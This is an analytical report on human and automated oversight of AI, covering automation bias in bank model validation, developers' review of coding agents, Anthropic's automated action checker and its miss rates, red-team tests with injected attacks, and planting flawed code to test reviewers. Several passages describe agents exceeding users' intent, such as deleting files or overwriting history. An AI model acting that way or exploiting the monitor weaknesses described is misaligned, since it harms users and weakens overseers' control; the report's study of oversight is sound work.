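American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* describes a survey in which the information company Wolters Kluwer asked 230 American bank professionals which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety framework. Automation bias came first, chosen by 34%, while 27% chose misaligned incentives, 21% a skills gap and 17% "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without the organisation's approval.

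The seven-point gap between the top two answers is too small to rank them reliably. Even if the respondents were a random sample of bank professionals, the gap would have a margin of error of about ten points. The answers also overlap. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer, who had expected incentives or skills to come first, told American Banker that people are likely to defer to the AI if their employer rewards them for speed. A respondent who had seen this happen could have chosen either of the top two answers. The survey measures what bankers fear, which may differ from what goes wrong in their reviews.

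In McKinsey's survey of mainly European banks, the number of validations had risen by more than 10% in a year, and about 80% of banks expected more models to need validation in the next. A validation team that stays the same size while its work grows by 10% a year has about 9% less time for each validation after one year and 25% less after three.

Automation could make up for this. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, estimates that automation can cut validation time by 30% to 50%. A saving of 30% would offset more than three years of 10% growth. Software can run standard tests and assemble a report quickly, so validators could spend the saved time examining a model's assumptions. But a bank might reduce the team instead, and the smaller team would then produce more reports while thinking less about each one.

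The standing of these teams varies a good deal, according to *The loneliness of the model risk manager*. Some executives described managers who press validators until an inconvenient result looks more acceptable. Others named Barclays and, perhaps surprisingly after its 2012 trading losses, JPMorgan as banks that take the work seriously. They thought it helps if the chief executive or chief risk officer is comfortable with quantitative questions. A former head of model risk at a large American bank said that banks that don't really believe in independent challenge often appoint a chief risk officer from the business side who won't get in the business's way.

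Validators often report to the chief risk officer, who also relies on models to measure the bank's risks. Even when that officer is strong-minded, validators can be in the awkward position of having to criticise models their own boss depends on. Reporting to a board committee would avoid the conflict, but board members may struggle to follow a technical dispute.

The executives also said they get more attention from boards when they talk about efficiency and faster validation. This may help them keep their budgets, but validators sometimes have to delay a profitable model, and that may be harder for a team that has justified itself by its speed.

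### AI tools that skip validation

Many banks didn't validate their generative AI tools. Most classed Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, and similar applications as productivity tools instead of models, according to *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, a 2026 comment article. This let staff start using them quickly. At least two large American banks, Bank of America and Goldman Sachs, validated such tools by default.

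There were reasonable arguments for skipping the step. The 2011 guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a tool that drafts emails doesn't obviously fit that definition. Generative AI may also give different answers to the same question, which makes conventional backtesting difficult. The head of AI at a large global bank said nobody can validate a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which many applications are built.

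Krishan Kumar Sharma, who works on model risk at Citi, accepts that foundation models are hard to validate in the traditional sense. But Sharma still wants banks to classify generative AI systems and the applications built on them as models, and to validate them before use to identify risks such as hallucination (false information presented as fact). Sharma bases this on tests whose results are confidential, so outsiders can't judge how much the validation found.

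A bank can learn a lot about one use of a tool without validating the foundation model for every purpose. To test summaries of loan applications, it could take 200 old applications, have experienced lenders list the important facts in each, and count how many the summaries omit or get wrong. It couldn't do this for every use of a general assistant, and for most emails it wouldn't be worth the effort. McKinsey recommends deciding what counts as a model by its role in decisions, which would include the loan summaries and exclude the emails.

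Few banks have got that far. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of European banks had updated their definition of a model to cover the risks of generative AI, 18% had developed standards for validating it, and 4% had built dedicated validation tools. American banks face less outside pressure because the 2026 guidance excludes generative AI. Regulators still expect a bank's own governance to cover whatever it leaves out.

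The banks that skipped validation in this way decided that speed mattered more than the check. This wasn't complacency in the strict sense, because the tools had no long record in banking, but it may encourage complacency later. If a tool isn't on the bank's list of models, there may be no validation report, no monitoring threshold and nobody responsible for noticing when staff begin to use it for more important work. Confidence in the tool will then depend mostly on which errors its users happen to notice.

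Sharma calls human review the most important single control against hallucinations. A bank that skips validation depends on that review even more, but also makes it harder, because reviewers don't know which mistakes the tool tends to make.

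## Reviewing the work of AI agents

The best measurements of how people review generative AI come from software development, where developers hand much of their work to agents. A coding agent reads a developer's files, writes code, runs commands and uses the results to decide what to do next. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that this gives the developer two things to check: the code the agent produces and the actions it takes along the way. An agent can write good code and delete the wrong folder in the same session.

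### Ways to oversee an agent

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarises interviews in which developers described four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, agreeing on a plan with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result afterwards. Watching usually involves permission prompts, which pause the agent until the developer allows or refuses a command or file change. The developer can also interrupt the agent at any time. The finished work normally becomes a pull request (a proposed change to the shared code), which a colleague reviews before accepting.

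A permission prompt shows the command but often not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script. A developer who approves it lets the agent run whatever the script contains. The researchers examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information (a few reports fit both descriptions). Closer attention would probably have helped little in those 31 cases. The reports cover only sessions that went wrong, so they can't show how often unread approvals cause damage.

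### What experienced users do differently

In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined how people's use of its coding agent, Claude Code, changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

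People may check less as their confidence grows, but Anthropic also found that they were less involved when the work was harder. Among agents that other companies had built on its models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

Anthropic favors a different interpretation, that experienced users change how they oversee the agent. Instead of approving each action, they watch what the agent does and intervene when something goes wrong. A new user who approves every action has little reason to interrupt, so it makes sense that both figures rise with experience.

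The interruption figures are weak evidence for this. They don't show whether the people who approve everything automatically are the ones who interrupt. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, which is the sort of oversight Anthropic has in mind. But in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in others the user already had what they needed. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users approve each action partly because that is the default setting. The most experienced users are also unusual and may have worked differently from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by February averaged about five a day.

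Interrupting an agent is a good way to correct its direction. A developer who sees it redesigning the wrong part of a program can stop it after a few minutes and lose little work. Interruption works poorly against a single harmful command, which may finish before anyone has read it. Experienced users may be overseeing the agent's direction more and its individual commands less, so the two readings are compatible.

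Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many commands do lasting harm. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions of other companies' agents were irreversible, although its own model classified them. If nearly all actions are easy to undo, the burden of approving each one outweighs the benefit, and the company concludes that regulators shouldn't require people to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent and benefits from that conclusion, but its later research gives a better reason to doubt that such approvals protect anyone.

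### People compared with an automated checker

In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated checker the default on most of its Claude Code plans. The checker is a second AI model that decides whether each potentially risky action may go ahead. Anthropic had compared it with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one, which would not actually run. The testers caught 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the checker blocked 937 of them (89%).

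Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the other numbers follow from that:

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A company that used both the testers and the checker would have caught 943 commands, only six more than with the checker alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were evidently hard for both. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of six.

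The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Real users reject 3% of all permission requests. If the testers rejected harmless requests at a similar rate, then late in a session they were barely more likely to reject a dangerous command than a harmless one. Fatigue is a plausible cause, but the testers who saw the most prompts may also have been those who clicked through them fastest.

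Developers working on their own projects might review more carefully than the testers, who had nothing they cared about at risk. But many developers don't review commands at all. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so in those sessions the checker has no human review to replace.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those with the checker. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the percentages depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. For example, the same number of harmful sessions in each group, 24, would produce these percentages if the safety systems had flagged 380 manual sessions and 1,000 with the checker. People who chose the checker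 may also have used the agent for different work.

### False alarms

Judging the checker's 89% catch rate also requires knowing its false alarm rate, which the August announcement doesn't give for this test. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports rates for an earlier version. That version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic's staff were using. It missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data and 17% of real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

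The checker works in two stages. The first is a fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, which blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real dangerous ones. The second, slower stage reviews the actions the filter flagged. It removed most of the false alarms but also released some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate to 17%.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A person watching their own project would know what they had meant by the request.

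False alarms from this checker do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task, but they make the number of blocks hard to interpret. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories on Anthropic's website, the software company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions included a block, which the article presents as evidence that the checker is useful. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per action, about 10% of sessions with 25 checked actions would include a block even if the agent never did anything dangerous.

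Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because people are likely to use an agent more if it stops less often. The company reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions with the checker, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more pull requests. The engineering post is more cautious than the August announcement and describes the checker as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Both recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure.

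Commercial interest alone doesn't convincingly explain a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%. In the experiment, the checker was much better than hurried testers at recognising clearly dangerous commands, but this doesn't show how it compares with someone who is paying attention.

### When human approval does better

An experiment without Anthropic's involvement had a different result. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent handling everyday tasks such as email and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, a second relied on an automated checker, and a third set rules in advance about spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

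Yan's figures imply that people who approved every action blocked about 60% of the excessive ones, compared with about 54% for the checker. The study is too small for that difference to mean much, but people clearly did not do much worse than the checker. Participants had only 18 decisions to make, each with a description of the action. More than a third of the actions were excessive, so participants were often reminded that the agent could go wrong. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 harmless ones.

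Asking people less often might therefore make them more careful. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because attention is limited, a system that asks for approval of everything can be less safe than one that asks rarely. This is plausible given Anthropic's figures. If people catch 17% of dangerous commands when they are fresh and 5% after many prompts, they will catch more with a filter that shows them only a few requests, as long as those include at least three in ten of the dangerous ones.

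But in Yan's experiment, the people who set rules in advance blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, even though they saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most of their decisions. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through, they approved 133 when asked. It is unclear why they approved more than the people without rules, but they may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk.

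Some engineers decide what to review by how much damage an error could do. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto who uses the checker for most work but approves each action by hand when the agent can alter live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, also gives approval by hand before the agent sends comments to other teams. Anthropic chose to feature these customers, but their approach fits the cost-benefit argument.

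### Reviewing the code

Code review happens after the agent has finished, and usually involves someone other than the person who gave it the task. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public software projects at 224 organisations that develop AI. In early 2024, before coding agents became common, human reviewers left about four comments per thousand lines of reviewed code. By June 2026, that rate had fallen to 36% of its early 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for other changes. Yet the share of these other changes that a human reviewed stayed near 80%.

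Much of the decline comes from larger changes. The counts that Bodkin and colleagues publish allow a breakdown:

| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI detected | June 2026, AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per reviewed change | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Comments per reviewed change | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Comments per thousand lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |

Reviewers left about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and the rest of the fall in comments per line reflects the extra lines in each change. Someone should have examined those lines if a developer or an agent wrote them, but the line totals include files that software generates automatically, which a reviewer can reasonably skip.

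The comparison between the two kinds of change is also uncertain. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI in 17% of all changes, but many tools leave no trace, so the rest include some AI-assisted work. The set of projects also changed over time, but that explains only a little of the decline, because the June 2026 figures were 36% and 52% in projects that were active throughout.

Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, because a reviewer may read a change carefully and find nothing to criticise. AI tools may also have removed the small faults that used to attract comments, or an automated reviewer may have pointed them out first. The evidence suggests that review has become less thorough, but the 64% fall in comments per line doesn't measure the size of any fall in attention.

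### More output without more reversals

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The company reached its target after ten months. Reviewers couldn't keep up, and automated reviewers took over much of the work:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
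| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with comments | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comments | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. Together with the shares in the table, this implies that about nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The number that received human comments also rose, by roughly two-thirds, so reviewers as a group were doing more work than before but could not keep up with the volume.

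Excessive trust in AI explains this less well. After the company set its target, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance. Reviewers who trusted AI too much would be expected to accept these changes quickly and with few comments.

The lighter review had no visible effect on how often the company reverted changes (undid them after merging them into the shared code). Reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes. One could reasonably argue that the company had been reviewing too much.

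However, reverts reveal only some mistakes. A revert happens only if someone notices a problem, traces it to a change and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. This usually happens when new code breaks something important straight away. A security flaw that nobody has exploited won't cause a revert, and neither will code that works but is needlessly hard to maintain. With fewer people reading the code, a flat revert rate may also mean that fewer defects are noticed.

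Agents may also have changed how developers respond to a mistake. If an agent can repair a defect in minutes, a developer has less reason to undo the whole change. He et al. found that bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times while all changes rose 1.8 times. The extra fixes might repair old defects that nobody had time for before, or new ones that AI introduced, and the data don't show which. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to submit a fix than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers couldn't see whether a fix changed the same files as the AI-written change.

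He et al. conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, which seems right. To learn whether the missing human reviews had been catching many problems, researchers would need records of failures in use or a careful review of a random sample of accepted changes.

### How AI companies check their own code

The companies that develop AI also depend on it to write and check their own software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Anthropic estimated that its models led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. A model leads a task when it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues note that this person does not have to understand the work.

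Some employees of AI companies admit that they often don't review the work of AI agents. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher said staff had no real choice but to ask a second AI model to read what the first had written, and that this was a recent change. These are individual remarks and may not be typical.

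Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a stage of AI adoption in which automatic reviews check agents' work and people step in only for exceptions. He said Anthropic was at that stage and moving towards one with hundreds or thousands of agents. The company also uses its automated checker by default for its own work with Claude Code, and says the checker once stopped an agent from shutting down hundreds of processors that were training AI models.

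That case shows that a checker can prevent expensive accidents, but a subtle error in training code would be much harder to catch. It might pass every automatic test and end up in a new model, which the company would have to retrain to remove the error. Bodkin and colleagues therefore want auditors to question researchers about whether they understand their own projects. Their data on public projects can't show how closely AI companies review private code. They also note that no leading AI company publishes measures of how well its staff understand what agents produce.

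### Using a second model as the checker

Automated checkers can examine every item, and fatigue doesn't affect their performance. In Anthropic's experiment, the checker's catch rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. This makes a second model appealing wherever people review the first one's work carelessly.

Breeden (2025), in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management*, proposes a way for banks and insurers to check a generative AI model's answers with a second model. Breeden runs an analytics firm and leads an association of model risk managers. Under the proposal, staff write a list of assertions that should be true of any acceptable answer. If a bank's model answers customers' questions about credit cards, for example, the interest rate in an answer must match the bank's product database, and the answer must not promise that an application will succeed. The second model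 compares a sample of answers with each assertion and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Breeden prefers this to asking the second model whether an answer is ethical or accurate, because the second model would then have to interpret those words and might share the first model's biases.

Having a checker flag actions for review also gives the person a much better task. Suppose one agent action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the checker catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, the rates Anthropic reported for an earlier version of its checker. Out of 100,000 actions, it would flag about 483, of which 83 would be dangerous. About one in six of the actions the person reviews would therefore be dangerous, compared with one in 1,000 without the checker. It should be easier to stay alert when problems are that common, and the reviewer would have far more time for each action.

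#### Shared blind spots

The assertions leave the second model less room to interpret a rule, but they catch only the problems that the bank's staff thought to include. If nobody expected that the model might give tax advice, no assertion will catch it. Two similar models may also misread an assertion in the same way, however precisely the staff worded it.

Evidence from scientific publishing suggests that AI reviewers make similar judgments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two humans and 5.1% for a human and an AI. A second AI reviewer therefore added fewer new criticisms than a human would have. But most of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct, so a mixed panel could find more than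 humans alone. Reviewers that make the same criticisms are also more likely to miss the same errors, though they don't necessarily do so.

Limiting what a checker sees can make it more independent. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its checker so that the agent can't persuade it that a dangerous action is safe. In the company's tests, the checker did worse when it could read the explanations. Hiding them helps even if both models have the same weaknesses, because the checker at least doesn't start from the agent's account of events.

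#### Complacency about the checker

People may also come to trust the checker too much. In the example above, 17 dangerous actions get past it, or about one in every 5,900 it allows. Someone who reviews the allowed actions has an even duller job than before and a reason to assume that the checker has already caught any problem. Anthropic's testers added only six catches to the checker's 937, and they didn't know that a checker would also examine the commands.

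It may therefore make sense to stop asking people to approve actions that the checker allows. The organisation would still need to measure how many dangerous actions get through. At a rate of one in 5,900, random samples would rarely contain any, so the organisation would have to plant some.

#### Validating the checker

An automated checker is itself a model, and an organisation that relies on one needs to validate it. To test Anthropic's checker, Apollo Research spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into real coding sessions, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve the checker. Apollo then tested the improved version with attacks Anthropic had not seen. It caught about half of the attacks the original version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. The overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Testing with unseen attacks matters because a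 developer can easily fix the known failures without making the checker better at recognising new ones.

A second outside test provides weaker evidence about the checker. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether hidden instructions in web pages and other sources could hijack an agent. With the checker switched on, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models. But without it, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or less than one success in 720, so there were almost no successful attacks for the checker to stop. The test also covered only 72 scenarios, each repeated ten times.

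Such results also go out of date. OpenAI released a new version of its checker shortly before Anthropic published its comparison, and Anthropic warned that this could change the results.

#### A fallback that works

Breeden expects that some generative AI systems will fail badly and that managers will be reluctant to switch them off because the business depends on them. The proposal therefore requires a bank to have a fallback and to set performance limits in advance. If a system breaches those limits, the bank must switch to the fallback. If the fallback is a simpler model, it should handle a small share of the work all the time, so that the bank knows it still functions. If the fallback is people, the bank needs enough trained staff who can start at once.

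The company that He and colleagues studied would find this difficult. To bring the share of changes reviewed by humans back up from 68% to 89%, each reviewer would have to examine about 30% more changes, even though their load has already doubled. The company could temporarily accept fewer changes instead, but it would give up some of the output it had ordered.

Claude Code's checker also has a fallback, which is to hand approval back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user may have spent hours on something else and must then work out what the agent has been doing before deciding whether to let it continue.

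## Keeping reviewers effective inside an organisation

Handing a decision back to a person helps only if that person can still judge it. Organisations can do a lot to preserve that ability, but researchers have tested most of the measures in laboratories or at airports, and few on people who review models. The measures also address different causes of empty approvals. Planted errors may make a bored reviewer more attentive, but they don't help a case manager who sees a mistake and approves it anyway for fear of losing their job.

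### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have the longest experience with seeded errors, the known mistakes that an organisation plants to measure its catch rate. Screeners almost never see a real bomb, so many airports use threat image projection, software that adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The system tells screeners when they have found a projected threat, missed one, or raised an alarm over a bag that had none (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*).

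Projecting fake threats into baggage X-rays should help because people miss more targets when targets are rare, and because screeners otherwise get almost no feedback. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that people searching simulated luggage missed fewer rare targets after short bursts in which targets were common and they were told whether they had answered correctly. The bursts mainly made them more willing to report a target, so a firm that plants errors in a model's output to test reviewers should expect more false alarms as well as more catches.

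The best field evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 1.2 million projected threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Detection rose during that time. Screeners may have become more skilled, but they may also have come to recognise the stored images, since the airport replaced as little as 10% of them a year. The study also had no comparison group working without projections, so it can't show that projections improved the detection of real weapons.

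Screeners who spotted more of the fake threats projected onto X-ray images also caught more real weapons. The airport regularly sent people through security with hidden weapons, and screeners caught 79% of those that went through the X-ray machine. Screeners whose projection scores were one standard deviation above average had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the weapon, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. But screeners caught projected threats more often than real ones, so the scores overstate how well they would do against a smuggler.

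One possible reason is that some projections look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images and judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or showed something no terrorist would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), the same researchers tested 83 other screeners and estimated that visual flaws raised the overall detection rate by only about one percentage point. Excluding bags with simple contents, where threats are easier to spot, made a much larger difference, lowering the detection rate by about ten points.

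Measurement can also lapse. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some American airports had not been sending their projection results to the national database, although the rules required it. The Transportation Security Administration issued new procedures in October 2016.

### Planting errors in a firm's own work

The payment company from the earlier examples could copy this fairly directly. A small team outside the review department would alter about 3% of payments before review, for instance by swapping two digits of an account number, and keep a list of them. Software would stop every altered payment from going out, whatever the reviewer decided. The reviewer would then learn the result and check the original payment in case it also contained a real error, just as a screener examines the bag again without the projected threat.

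The company would need patience to get a precise answer. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeded errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points either way. The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of seeds. For a reviewer who checks 50 payments a day, 3% of them seeded, the waiting times are:

| Seeded errors | Margin around 80% | Working days for one reviewer |
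|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11 points | 33 |
| 100 | 8 points | 67 |
| 200 | 6 points | 133 |
| 700 | 3 points | 467 |

Detecting a decline is harder still. To have a good chance of noticing that the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, the company needs about 300 seeds before the fall and 300 after it. It can pool a whole team's results to reach that number, but it will rarely have enough to judge one person. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projections per screener were enough for rough comparisons, but that decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, required an average of 214 per half-year. By the end of the study, the requirement had risen to 324 because most screeners were catching nearly everything and differed little.

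AI companies could test the staff who review their agents in the same way. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that companies plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They know of no AI company that has published such a test of its human reviewers. The small number of reviews is again a difficulty. Anthropic's staff read about 50 records of agents' work a week, so if 3% contained a planted flaw, collecting 50 results would take almost eight months.

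#### Realistic seeds

Obvious mistakes are a weak test of a reviewer. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a benchmark that began with 62 categories of error and 100 errors planted in research papers. AI systems caught these too easily for the test to be useful. Making the errors harder required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a paper's main measure was calculated.

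Planted omissions would be a good way to test model validators. A bank could delete the paragraph in a car-loan model's file admitting that the data contain no years of high unemployment, and see whether the validator asks about it. The closest precedent is the blind testing programme at the Houston Forensic Science Center, which Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019) describe in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*. The centre's quality staff invent cases with known answers and submit them as ordinary casework. Between 2015 and 2018, analysts completed 901 of these cases and recognised only 51 as tests. Disguising the tests is worth the effort because, as *Blind testing in firearms* notes, analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested.

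A bank validates far fewer models than a laboratory handles cases. If it plants a flaw in each of four files a year and validators catch three, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. The bank can still use the test to find weaknesses, but not to measure the catch rate. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* compares such tests with calibrating an instrument, where a pass doesn't guarantee accurate results in the field but a failure rules out any claim to accuracy. If validators overlook a missing paragraph, for example, the team learns of a specific weakness it can fix.

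#### Contamination and resentment

If the software that blocks deliberately altered payments fails, the company can send real money to the wrong account. Seeded items can also end up in customer records or in the data used to retrain the model, so the company should be able to trace and remove every one. For actions that it can't reliably intercept, it should test reviewers on copies in a separate environment and accept that they may guess that they are being tested.

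Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them. In 2021 maintainers of the Linux operating system learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had, without asking them, sent deliberately flawed code to see whether they would accept it. The maintainers stopped taking contributions from the university and reviewed its earlier ones. An employer can avoid most of this distrust by announcing the programme in advance without saying which items are seeded, as airports do.

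How the employer uses the results also matters. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, include planted errors in a long list of possible measures, but warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people will work towards whatever score the employer uses. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A payment reviewer treated this way could catch more planted errors by rejecting more payments. The company should therefore also count wrongly rejected payments, and respond to a missed error by offering a break or training instead of a reprimand. American Banker reports that Leigh Coney, a consultant, suggests sharing anonymous results with the whole team.

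Finally, the company should measure how often reviewers stop errors, not just how often they notice them. The experts in *EduPanel* often disagreed with the AI's planted mistakes but left their own ratings unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

Seeding errors directly addresses lapses of attention, and the feedback may build some skill. It can also expose reviewers who are saving effort, although they may respond by learning to recognise the seeded errors. If reviewers report seeded errors but approve work with similar real ones, the likely cause is how the organisation treats people who object, and more seeding won't fix that.

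### Experience of failure

Training can also expose reviewers to the model's mistakes before they start to rely on it. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), using a process-control simulation like the one in Manzey's later study. All 24 participants learned that the automated aid could give wrong diagnoses, and half also experienced some during training. That half later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than the other half, but still not completely. The researchers concluded that experience of failure reduces complacency but may not be enough to prevent it.

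The training probably works by convincing reviewers that errors actually happen. If so, its effect should fade over months without another error, which an experiment of this length couldn't detect. Reviewers may also learn to look only for the failures they have seen. A company could repeat the training with recent mistakes from its own model, including ones that reviewers missed. Unlike a general warning, this would also help reviewers who lack the skill to recognise an error.

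A warning alone can have some effect on how much people check an AI system's recommendations. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose between job applicants with help from an AI dashboard. Participants who read that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more than those who received only general information. Participants who checked more also tended to choose better-suited applicants.

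In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Lijo isolated the effect of expectations on an AI reviewer, which checked briefs drafted by another model. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief than when told the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. People may respond less sharply, since the AI reviewer had explicit costs to weigh and tended to check either everything or almost nothing.

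When a model is very reliable, telling reviewers its true error rate gives them a reason to check less. Exaggerating the rate would work only until they noticed. It is better to tell them where the errors are and what they cost. Reviewers who hear that one payment in 1,000 is wrong may relax, but they will know where to look if they are told that most of the expensive errors are in payments to new suppliers.

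### Accountability

Reviewers who skip checks to save effort might check more if they had to answer for the result. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes failed. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from relying on the aid. Accountability for other parts of the task did not reduce these errors, so a company that measures reviewers mainly on speed may not get this benefit.

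The results with professionals are less encouraging. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the same idea with airline pilots in the 1990s, telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but that may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. In the job-applicant experiment, Kupfer and colleagues told some participants that they were responsible for the decision. They expected this to increase checking, but it did not.

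The difference may be that a student who expects to justify a decision has a reason to collect evidence for it. Telling reviewers "you are responsible" adds little if nobody will ever ask them to explain a decision, and most have already read as much in their job description. A company could choose a few approvals each month and ask the reviewer to explain what they checked. It should choose correct approvals as well as wrong ones, because if it asks only after disasters, a reviewer of a reliable model can expect never to be asked.

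Holding reviewers accountable can do harm when they lack the time or authority to review properly. Worrying more won't help a case manager with 40 patients meet a higher standard. Reviewers may also protect themselves by overruling a good model or writing long justifications that nobody reads.

### Forming a judgement first

Reviewers who see the model's answer first may never form their own opinion. Requiring them to give an opinion before they see the answer should prevent this, and leaves a record of what they thought. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken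 together, these designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but they still accepted many. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, so a company that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject them.

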